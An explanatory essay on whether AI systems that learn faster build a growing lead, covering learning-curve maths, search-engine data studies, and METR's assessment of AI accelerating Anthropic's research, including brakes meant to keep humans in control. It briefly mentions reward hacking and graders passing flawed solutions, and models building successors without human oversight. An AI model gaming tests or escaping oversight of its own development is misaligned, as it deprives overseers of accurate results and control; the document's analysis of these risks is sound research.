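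Trained people designed about 90% of the tasks. When the team asked a language model for ideas, the model often produced unrealistic files, strings of unrelated steps, and tasks open to reward hacking. A training system that generated its own tasks would have to overcome the same faults, or the AI it trained would practice the wrong things.

### Whether a model can practise open-ended work

Patel lists other tasks that nobody can simulate well enough to practice on, such as starting a business, winning a court case or helping a candidate win an election. The results can take months or years, and nobody can rerun an election a thousand times to find out which decision determined the result.

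In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI systems that automate AI research will not quickly become superhuman at everything else, because getting good at a task requires practice and most tasks cannot be practised inside a data centre. Programmers' code is a direct record of their work. For most other jobs, the written record consists of descriptions and advice, and Reed compares learning from it to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Learning more from each example would not help where there are no relevant examples.

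Reed gives two reasons why simulation won't fill the gap. The first is that when a model improves itself in isolation, there is no way to tell whether it is getting better at the real task or only at the test. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. As evidence, he cites a finding that software maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a programming test. Checking is relatively easy in programming, so tests may mislead developers even more in politics or business.

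His second reason is more speculative. The price customers will pay for a new product depends on preferences they may reveal only when someone offers it to them. Reed thinks no simulator, however intelligent, could supply this information, because it doesn't exist until the product reaches the market. He illustrates the point with *Twilight Imperium*, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and other players usually wreck it within minutes.

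A simulation can be useful without being perfect. Patel describes EfficientZero, a program that learned a simulation of each Atari video game as it played. For every step in the real game, it played dozens of simulated ones. Patel thinks that with two hours of real play, it would probably beat a person who was also new to the game. Future models might do something similar at work. After a session with a user, a model would build practice tasks based on what it had seen and train on them overnight, which Patel calls "dreaming". He considers this much more speculative than the Atari result, because an office is harder to simulate than a video game.

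People also practice in their imagination. Klein's fire commanders learned partly from imagined fires, but they kept going to real ones, which would have exposed any serious error in their understanding of how fire spreads.

AI developers have a second reply, which Patel also sets out. Practice on millions of checkable tasks may teach a model general skills, such as recovering from mistakes and exploring unfamiliar problems, so that it needs little practice at any new job. Evidence for this is growing. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to work out how unfamiliar environments behave, and that it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. This is strong evidence against the view that AI systems can do well only at what they have practised. It is weaker evidence against Reed's argument about markets, because the test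 environments have fixed rules and give quick feedback, much like Go.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Reed accepts that superintelligence is possible and expects it to come through wide use in the real economy. A good simulation could greatly reduce the number of real attempts a model needs, but the developer would still have to check it against reality occasionally, and in some fields each check is slow.

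## When faster learning produces a growing lead

A short, purely illustrative mathematical model can show when faster learning produces a growing lead, a fixed lead or no lead. Researchers have measured how quickly errors fall with more data in several fields and, in web search, how strongly better quality attracts users. But they have only rough estimates of how many more examples an AI system needs than a person.

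### Speed alone

Suppose that a learner's error rate, e, falls as the number of cases it has learned from, n, grows:

e = a·n^(−b)

The constant a is the error rate after one case, and b sets how steep the learning curve is. If b is 0.3, each doubling of cases cuts the error rate by about 19%. Human practice follows a similar curve. In the earlier example, the time for a task falls by 20% with every doubling, which corresponds to a b of 0.32.

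Now let a professional and an AI system follow the same curve, with the AI system handling k times as many cases in any period. Its error rate is

a·(kn)^(−b) = k^(−b) × a·n^(−b)

which is k^(−b) times the professional's. This ratio doesn't depend on n, so it never changes. With k = 1,000 and b = 0.3, the AI system always makes about 0.13 times as many errors, or one for every eight of the professional's. Speed alone gives a fixed lead.

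The practical difference even shrinks as both learn from more cases. If a is 100%, the professional gets 25% of cases wrong after learning from 100, and the AI system gets 3.2% wrong after learning from 100,000. By the time the professional has seen 10,000 cases, their error rates are 6.3% and 0.8%, respectively. The professional still makes eight times as many errors, but the gap has fallen from 22 percentage points to 5.5.

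Hestness, Narang and colleagues measured b for neural networks in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained networks on increasingly large portions of a dataset, adjusting the network's size each time, and recorded how the error on new examples fell. The last two columns apply the formula to their results.

| Task | b | Data needed to halve the error | Error with 1,000 times the data |
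|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising images | 0.309 | 9 times as much | 0.12 times as high |
| Transcribing speech | 0.299 | 10 times | 0.13 times |
| Translating German to English | 0.128 | 220 times | 0.41 times |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 39,000 times | 0.64 times |

Theory had suggested a b of 0.5 or 1, so real networks learned much more slowly than expected. The same thousandfold advantage in cases lowers error a great deal in speech but fairly little in word prediction, although "error" in the last row measures how much probability the network gave to the right word, not how many mistakes it made. These networks are old, and their exponents may not hold for today's models. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, reports that most studies of deep networks find power laws, but with varying exponents. One study of error rates found values of 0.3 and 0.7.

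The lead stays fixed only if b is the same for both sides. If b is 0.3 for the AI system and 0.2 for the professional, the lead grows even without feedback from earlier gains, but slowly. When both have a hundred times as much experience, it is 1.6 times as large. If the professional has the steeper curve, the AI system's lead shrinks. But with those two values swapped and k still at 1,000, the professional would need a million cases to catch up, more than almost any career provides.

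### The cost of learning less from each case

An AI system may need s times as many cases as a professional to learn the same lesson. Its experience is then equivalent to only k/s times the professional's, and its error rate is (k/s)^(−b) times the professional's. The AI system leads only if k is greater than s.

Suppose the AI system handles 1,000 times as many cases as the professional and b is 0.3. If it needs 100 times as many cases to learn each lesson, it makes half as many errors as the professional. If it needs 1,000 times as many, the two make the same number of errors, and if it needs 10,000 times as many, it makes twice as many errors. The developer could then match the professional by running ten times as many copies of the system, as long as the updates could use the data from all of them.

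In the earlier comparison, a model trains on up to a million times as many words as a person hears and reads. That ratio probably overstates s for most jobs, because the model learns about far more subjects than any person does. The value of s also depends on what the learner already knows. A model that has read the medical literature may need few examples to learn a hospital's procedures, just as an experienced nurse would.

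Better methods can reduce s. Hestness and colleagues found that improved network designs and training algorithms lowered the whole learning curve without making it steeper, which in this model is the same as needing fewer cases per lesson. In one comparison, switching training algorithms reduced the error by about 5%. With the b they measured for that task, the same improvement would have required about 70% more data without the switch.

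If s falls by the same factor for every developer, their relative positions stay the same, but those with little data can reach a useful level sooner. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) argues that companies with a lot of data may still gain more, because they tend to have other assets that make better AI more valuable to them.

The power law also fails when there is very little data. In the image experiments, networks trained on fewer than about 25 pictures of each type of object did hardly better than guessing. When a new disease appears, an AI system learning from scratch might therefore gain nothing from the first few dozen patients, while a physician could already compare them with patients who had similar illnesses.

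### When better performance brings in more cases

One way a lead could compound is through demand. A better system attracts more users, who supply more cases to learn from. Let quality be n^b, so that halving the error doubles the quality, and let m measure how strongly quality raises the flow of new cases. If m is 0, quality has no effect. If m is 1, doubling the quality doubles the flow. The number of cases then grows at the rate

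dn/dt = k·n^(bm)

The product bm determines how the AI system's case count grows. Suppose a professional and an AI system each start with 1,000 cases. The professional adds 1,000 a year, and the AI system initially adds 2,000 a year. If bm is 0.5 and n is the AI system's case count in thousands, the equation becomes dn/dt = 2√n, whose solution after t years is n = (1 + t)².

| Years | Professional | AI, no feedback | AI, bm = 0.5 | AI, bm = 1 |
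|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 7,400 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 9,000 | 55,000 |
| 5 | 6,000 | 11,000 | 36,000 | 22 million |
| 10 | 11,000 | 21,000 | 121,000 | 485 billion |

Without feedback, the AI system never has more than twice the professional's cases. When bm is between 0 and 1, its lead widens as a power of time. In the fourth column, the AI system has twice as many cases as the professional after one year and 11 times as many after ten. With b at 0.3, the professional makes 23% more errors than the AI system after one year and about twice as many after ten. This is a compounding advantage, but the professional would take another 28 years to reach three times as many errors.

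When bm is 1, growth is exponential, and within ten years the AI system would need more cases than the world could supply. Growth is even faster when bm is above 1. If bm were 1.5, the AI system in this example would have 4,000 cases after six months, 100,000 after about eleven months and an infinite number after exactly one year. That is impossible, so something outside the equation, such as a shortage of users or computing power, would have to slow growth first.

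Exponential growth requires users to respond very strongly to better quality. If b is 0.3, halving the error takes ten times as many cases, so halving it must also make new cases arrive ten times as fast. With the b that Hestness and colleagues measured for predicting words, new cases would have to arrive 39,000 times as fast. A flat learning curve therefore makes runaway growth from users' data very unlikely, however many users there are. The next section applies a similar equation to another source of feedback, AI systems that speed up AI research.

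Professionals can benefit from feedback too. The heart specialists with the lowest death rates may have attracted more patients and so gained more practice. If both learners had a bm of 0.5, the AI system in the example would approach four times the professional's number of cases and stay there, so its lead would again be fixed. The lead keeps growing only if feedback is stronger for the AI system. That seems likely where demand is high, because a developer can run more copies of the system, while a surgeon's working hours are limited.

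### Waiting, uncertainty and change

Some steps in a learning loop take the same time however fast the computers are. If 20% of the loop cannot be shortened and the developer makes the rest x times as fast, the whole loop speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/x)

If one hour of Composer's five-hour loop is unavoidable waiting for users, making the other steps ten times as fast would make the whole loop 3.6 times as fast. Making them a hundred times as fast would make it 4.8 times as fast, and the limit is five. If a medical lesson takes a year to appear and another four months to process, eliminating the processing would speed up the loop by only a third.

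A second limit is error that learning cannot remove. Two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, and some recorded outcomes are wrong. Hestness and colleagues expected learning curves to flatten for such reasons. They confirmed this on artificial problems but had not reached the limit in any of the real tasks. Suppose the irreducible error is 5% in the earlier example, where the professional always made eight times as many errors. After 100 cases, the professional's error rate would be 30% and the AI system's 8%, a ratio of less than four. After 10,000 cases, the rates would be about 11% and 6%, a ratio of less than two. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that forecasting has such a ceiling, not far above the performance of the best human forecasters.

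Fast updates have a different benefit when the right answers change. Suppose 2% of the facts that matter in a job change each month. A developer releases a new model every two months, and its training data end a month before release. The model's knowledge is on average two months old while people are using it, so about 4% of those facts are out of date. If the developer updated the model every day with one day's delay, only about 0.1% would be out of date. Updating it every five hours with five hours' delay would reduce that to 0.02%, an improvement few users would notice.

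This benefit lasts as long as the world keeps changing, but it need not compound. The frequently updated model is about four percentage points better on those facts in the first year and still about four points better in the tenth. Similarly, the older physicians who did worse on exam questions where the standard of care had changed need not fall further out of date if they keep studying at a steady pace.

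Change can also stop a lead from growing, because old cases lose their value. Suppose the learners in the table lost half of their experience's value each year. The professional would level off at 2,000 useful cases. With a bm of 0.5, the AI system would level off at 16,000, where 2√n equals half of n (with n in thousands). Its lead would then stay the same, and the professional would make almost twice as many errors. Hagiu and Wright similarly argue in *Is knowledge power?* that if data go stale quickly, a leading company can't use its old data to gain a lasting advantage.

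### The conditions for a growing lead

Taken together, the model and its limits suggest six conditions:

1. Feedback is prompt and accurate.
2. There is still headroom.
3. Lessons transfer from past cases to new ones.
4. The learner keeps its old skills as it gains new ones.
5. Gains in performance speed up later learning.
6. Rivals cannot simply copy the gains.

A faster learner can sustain a lead only if it gets good feedback, has room to improve, can transfer what it learns to new tasks, and retains it. The lead compounds only if these gains speed up later learning. A developer can keep the lead only if rivals cannot copy what it has learned.

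The model counts every case as equally useful, which makes it easy to overlook whether learning from one case transfers to another. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, tested this with Amazon's sales forecasts. Forecasts for a product improved as Amazon collected a longer history of its sales, although each additional period helped less. With a few exceptions, having more products in the same category did not improve forecasts. A company with ten times as many products would therefore have ten times as much data without being much better at forecasting sales of any one product. Forecasts also improved over time for reasons other than the amount of data, probably because Amazon adopted better models and technology.

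Forgetting after an update lowers the effective value of n in the same way as stale data.

### Data and market leaders

Economists have studied feedback from data because it could let a market leader shut out its competitors. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model two companies whose products improve as more people use them. Each period, all customers choose the company that offers the better combination of quality and price. The winner improves its product by learning from them, so it keeps winning by a growing margin.

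A company with less data can still win if it has more left to learn. Suppose the established company has learned all it can from its customers, adding 10 points to its product's value. A newcomer's learning adds nothing in the first period, 4 points in the second, 8 in the third and 12 from then on. The products are otherwise identical. If both companies value each period's profit at 90% of the previous period's, the newcomer's learning is worth an average of 9.8 points, and the established company keeps the market. At 95%, the average is 10.8, and the newcomer wins by selling below cost until its product is good enough. This example of their rule is invented, and it assumes that the newcomer can afford the losses and that everyone knows how both products will improve.

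Other models also give conflicting results on whether small leads grow. In the simulations in *The Perils of Exploration under Competition* (2019), even a small advantage in data led to a large difference in market share. But in *Equilibrium Characterization for Data Acquisition Games* (2019), where two companies could buy more data at a fixed price, the gap between them always narrowed on average. Whether a lead grows depends on how companies get their data and how customers respond, so it has to be measured.

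Pooling data can also change how much companies want to collect. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (Tong and Manea, 2026) models two companies whose robots or other machines learn from use. Each company chooses how many machines to install, which determines how well its machines perform in the next period. If the learning curve is still steep after the companies combine their data, pooling encourages both to install more machines early on, because better software makes every machine more valuable. If the curve has nearly flattened, each company can rely on the other's data and has less reason to install machines of its own. Either way, the companies install fewer than would be best for both, because neither counts the benefit of its data to the other.

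When two companies sell to the same customers, sharing what they learn raises both companies' output and pushes down prices, so they may prefer not to share at all. AI copies owned by rival companies may therefore share much less than the technology allows.

### What happened in web search

Web search is a good test because search engines have been learning from clicks for decades and one company dominates the market. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) measured how much Microsoft's Bing improves with data and how users respond to its quality.

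They used Bing's records to see how its results improved as it handled more searches for the same new query. Each doubling of searches raised the click-through rate (how often people click on the results) by a small, roughly constant amount. They estimate that Bing's average click-through rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8% if it had all of Google's data. This is a small gain from a large increase in data, since Google has about eight times Bing's share of the US desktop market.

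Users also responded weakly to quality. The researchers paid some Google users to try Bing and, for a random group of them, made Bing's results worse by reversing the order. Those users rated the results as less relevant, but Bing's market share in the group fell by only 3.4 percentage points, though the true effect could have been anywhere from zero to nine points.

When Allcott and colleagues combined the two measurements, feedback from data increased the effect of any change in market share by only about 1%. In the model above, this corresponds to a bm of roughly 0.01, far too low for a lead to grow noticeably. They call this part of their analysis speculative because it relies on strong assumptions and uses data from new queries only. But the feedback remained small even when they assumed the strongest response to quality that their experiment allowed.

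Google's large share seems to depend more on people's habits and beliefs. Of the Google users who accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks, a third chose to keep it afterwards, and many said it was better than they had expected. The researchers estimate that Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24% without users' inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs about quality. A company can therefore hold a large and lasting lead in users without a growing lead in learning.

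Averages can hide large differences between common and rare cases. For *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2025), Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues worked with Cliqz, a small German search engine, which kept its algorithm fixed and changed only the amount of data. More data made almost no difference to popular searches, where Cliqz's results were already about as good as Google's, but it substantially improved results for rare searches, which made up 74% of traffic.

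The two studies are consistent if returns to data diminish. Cliqz had far less data on rare searches than Bing, so additional data still improved its results substantially. Klein and colleagues conclude that small search engines need access to the leaders' data to compete, but that access alone probably wouldn't be enough. They also cite an experiment in which a Chinese search engine stopped using the market leader's data for its search suggestions, and clicks on the suggestions fell by 4.6%.

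Some evidence also suggests that simple estimates understate the value of scale. *Complementarities in learning from data* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2023) found that having more data about each Yahoo user helped the search engine learn faster from other users. A company with long histories of many people might therefore have a larger advantage than its number of searches suggests. An AI assistant that works with the same people for years could benefit in the same way.

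Search may also be a poor guide to fields where the last few errors matter most. Hagiu and Wright give the example of systems that prevent car crashes. Going from 90% to 99.99% accuracy takes a lot of driving data, but it may make the system safe enough to use widely. Demand could then rise sharply after a small gain in accuracy, so m could be high near that point. But once most drivers had the system, few new customers would be left to attract.

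Most AI models also differ from search engines in that people often use them through another company's product. Cursor, for example, has offered models from several developers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) points out that what such a company learns from its users mostly helps it use the same family of models, for example by showing it how to test a model and adapt it to a task. This favours the original developer, even if it never sees the data. The effect is weaker if a rival publishes its model's settings and tools, because the company can then reuse more of its work when it switches to that rival's model.

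### Whether rivals can copy the gains

A developer may learn faster than its rivals and still not keep its lead. Hagiu and Wright note that competitors can copy any improvement they can see, such as a new software feature, without the data that led to it. They can also buy similar data. Improvements hidden in a complicated process are harder to copy.

Developers can copy an AI model in a particularly direct way through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Those answers contain some of what the original model learned from millions of cases, so the second developer doesn't have to collect all those cases itself. In the model above, distillation gives the follower a large increase in n at low cost. But the follower can't learn from distillation what the leader's answers don't reveal, and the leader can limit who has access.

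The customer service experiment by Tablan and colleagues indicates roughly how much a follower can gain, although Mistral used Claude's written notes rather than its answers. The notes closed about half the gap between Mistral without notes and Claude at its best. The rest presumably reflected differences in ability that notes cannot transfer.

The recent history of the AI industry suggests that leads are hard to keep. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* tracks which language models offer the best performance for their price. A model usually stays in that group for only a few months, and over three years the number of developers with a model in it rose from two to eight. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of developers making language models grew from 9 to 47, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%.

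Patel observed in December 2025 that earlier sources of feedback, such as data from chatbot users and artificial training data, had done little to reduce competition. He suggested that rivals might be catching up by hiring each other's staff, hearing rumours or working out how a competitor's model was built. He expects on-the-job learning to have just as little effect on competition. He thinks the first version will be limited, using it will reveal roughly how it works, and other developers will soon have their own. If a system that learned as well as a person appeared all at once, its developer might gain a decisive lead, but he thinks gradual progress is much more likely.

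These figures do not rule out a growing lead. The OECD warns that data feedback, AI systems that improve themselves, and control over chips and data centres could entrench the leaders. Most models in the period it studied also learned little from their own use between releases, so there is no market evidence yet of what happens when that kind of learning becomes common.

Copying limits one developer's lead over another, but it does much less to protect human experts. When a rival reproduces an improvement, experts compete with two systems that have it instead of one, usually at a lower price. AI systems as a group could therefore build a growing lead over human experts even if no single developer stays ahead of the others for more than a few months.

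## AI systems that speed up AI research

AI research is the clearest candidate for a compounding advantage because the models it produces help with further research. A better programming model helps researchers build the next one, since much of AI research consists of writing code, running experiments and interpreting results, whereas a better model for reading X-rays does little to help anyone build its successor. Many experiments also give feedback within hours or days, and a new model can reach all of a company's researchers at once, so the work meets several of the conditions for a growing lead.

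### The feedback equation

Researchers often describe this feedback with an equation adapted from the economist Charles Jones's work on growth:

A'/A = c·R^λ·A^(−β)

A is software efficiency, meaning how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power, and A'/A is its growth rate. R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort speeds up progress, and it is usually below 1 because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves.

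When people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI systems did all of it, R could rise in step with A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research. Replacing R with A gives

A'/A = c·A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up only if r = λ/β is greater than 1, where r is the number of times efficiency eventually doubles for each doubling of research effort. This threshold resembles the one for feedback from users' data, where growth became exponential when bm reached 1.

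The table shows how long successive doublings of efficiency would take if λ were 0.5 and the first doubling took a year. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20 months | 108 years | 264 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 11 months | 7 months | 7.8 years |
| 3.6 | 9 months | 38 days | 4.1 years |

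If r is slightly above 1, growth keeps accelerating until something outside the equation stops it. But over ten doublings, an r of 1.2 saves only about two years compared with steady growth.

### Estimates of r

The values in the table come from a 2025 analysis by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, who simulated automated AI research with computing power held fixed. They used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a midpoint of 1.2. Values in this range can produce either runaway growth or progress that soon becomes very slow. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, have estimated r for several kinds of software, including chess programs and computer vision. Their estimates fall on both sides of 1, with wide margins of error.

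Better records of the past might not narrow the range much. If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, the equation implies that r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Suppose efficiency tripled every year. If effort grew 2.5-fold a year, r would be 1.2, but if it grew 3.5-fold, r would be 0.9. Nobody has measured research effort precisely enough to tell these cases apart. Researchers have to use rough substitutes such as the number of staff, which do not account for the staff's skill or how many chips they had. An r estimated from human researchers may also not hold once AI systems do the work.

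### Computing power for experiments

Researchers have to test their ideas by running experiments on chips. If AI systems can do unlimited thinking but the number of chips stays the same, progress could soon depend on how many experiments the chips can run.

How much this matters depends on whether labour can substitute for computing power. In a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses, software progress is proportional to

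labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

In one model, with computing power fixed, ten times as much labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast, and a thousand times as much makes it 45 times as fast. Extra labour always helps, but with diminishing returns. Other models treat labour and computing power as strict complements, so beyond some point more labour adds almost nothing.

Writing for Epoch AI in 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that research depends on experiments as well as thinking, so automating only the thinking would bring much smaller gains. Davidson replied to such arguments that plentiful AI labour could get more from the same chips by choosing experiments better, running them at a smaller scale and stopping bad ones early. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined the question in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four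 leading AI developers from 2014 to 2024. In their first model, labour and computing power were substitutes, which favours Davidson's view. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two became complements, which favours Erdil and Barnett's.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team spent eleven weeks at the company, doing the work of roughly 2.5 full-time employees. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

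METR mainly measured the progress of Anthropic's models with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. After October 2025, the score rose 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave rates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. All these figures are for well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum score on many of the tests.

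Readers cannot check METR's reasoning in full, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could speed up other developers. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. The public part of the report makes a reasonable case that progress sped up, but readers have to take much of the explanation on trust.

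### What caused the speed-up

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training computation is not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 may be the same one that OpenAI had in 2024, arriving later. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed that year, while Anthropic's showed no such change. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up. The usual explanation is reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI likewise found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, seemingly because of reasoning models.

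Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models count against a one-off improvement. The public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, but the internal models' scores rule that out. Those scores are less of a problem for nostalgebraist's explanation, a lasting change to a faster but steady rate, in which the speed-up would not compound. If AI systems were speeding up AI research enough for the gains to compound, the rate of progress should keep rising, but one year of scores is too short to show whether it will.

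Tadepalli raises a different objection. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but research also uses computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration falls to less than half after allowing for the likely increase. In Greenblatt's model, making software progress 2.5 times as fast takes 5.3 times as much labour if computing power for research stays fixed, but only 2.5 times as much if computing power grows along with labour.

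Combined figures can also mislead when one company overtakes another. In an earlier 2026 post, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that the leading AI companies' total revenue (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, total growth would speed up even if neither company's did. A trend in the best model from any company can change slope for the same reason, and one advantage of METR's focus on a single developer is that it avoids this problem.

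### From faster researchers to faster progress

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Capability depends on both software efficiency and training computation, so if only software speeds up, it has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.

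Software progress in turn depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in software, or 4 to 9 times. Greenblatt's exponents give a slightly lower range of 3.5 to 7.4. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help to keep up the new pace. Including this effect, Cotra puts the speed-up in labour at perhaps tenfold. She compares it to every researcher at Anthropic living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report their own speed-up as about twelvefold.

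The two figures are close, but neither is a measurement. Cotra's tenfold figure depends on AI having caused the acceleration, and it would be much lower if Tadepalli is right about computing power. METR (2026) also found, in its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, that a staff survey of model use gave little evidence about the overall risk from automated research, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

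Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback into three stages. Better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks the first stage is much stronger than he used to believe, because a moderate improvement in models brought a large increase in useful labour, and that the third is only a little stronger. On the second, he thinks the doubled pace of progress rules out the strictest views of the computing bottleneck, since progress sped up when labour grew faster and, on his reading, computing power did not. Tadepalli disputes this reading of computing power, which weakens the evidence against a bottleneck.

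Davidson also thinks a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later, especially if the best new methods work only in ever larger training runs. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the details.

Cotra warns that simply extrapolating a compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson thinks the feedback "could go either way" even after AI systems do all the research. If it is too weak to compound, he still expects full automation to bring a fixed gain in speed, making AI progress two to three times as fast.

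METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described early signs that this could change soon.

### Claude's share of the work

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each part. Mowshowitz reports that Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation is risky because Claude probably took over the easiest work first. Even if a model led 90% of the work, the tasks left to people could still determine how quickly the rest proceeds.

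The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) describes an internal Anthropic experiment in which Claude had to choose the next step at difficult moments in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This comes closer to measuring research ability than counting finished work does, since much of a researcher's day consists of such choices.

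Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's code by June 2026 and, according to a securities filing, more than 90% in September. According to the same filing, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. By METR's estimate, the models were improving only about twice as fast.

The difference arises because coding is only part of research, AI-written code may be longer than it needs to be, and researchers now also make things that were not worth the effort before, such as non-urgent charts. METR (2026) surveyed AI users and asked separately about speed and value, because people can save a great deal of time on tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

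Growth in code output is still some evidence of faster research. In a July note, METR (2026) considered Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, each line is as useful as before, and the rest of the work is no faster. A standard economic model then gives a research speed-up of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If half of the code is padding, useful output has risen only fourfold and the speed-up falls to 2.

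Controlled experiments would be better evidence, but they have become hard to run. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced software developers take 19% longer on their tasks. After a later version of the experiment, METR thinks the tools probably speed developers up now, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much (METR, 2026). It had cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

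### Slowing the loop on purpose

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the policy's early warning threshold. In a filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

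On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). The company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into better capabilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes making such a wait a legal requirement, set at 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could lengthen. The aim is to prevent AI models from building their successors without human intervention or understanding, which Amodei thinks they may soon be able to do.

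The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled how far these measures would push back two milestones. At the first, AI systems fully automate AI research. At the second, they can do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the median results:

| Brake | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
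|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days in the same modelling, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay happens once, and research continues in the meantime, so the training run can start in January with better methods. A waiting period, by contrast, applies to every model, so researchers always work with tools two weeks older than they could be. The slower research then delays the next set of tools, which is probably why the second milestone is delayed more than the first.

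These estimates are medians from a very uncertain model. They assume that Anthropic keeps the 14-day wait throughout the period, although it has adopted the rule only as an experiment. The estimates for the longer wait assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model.

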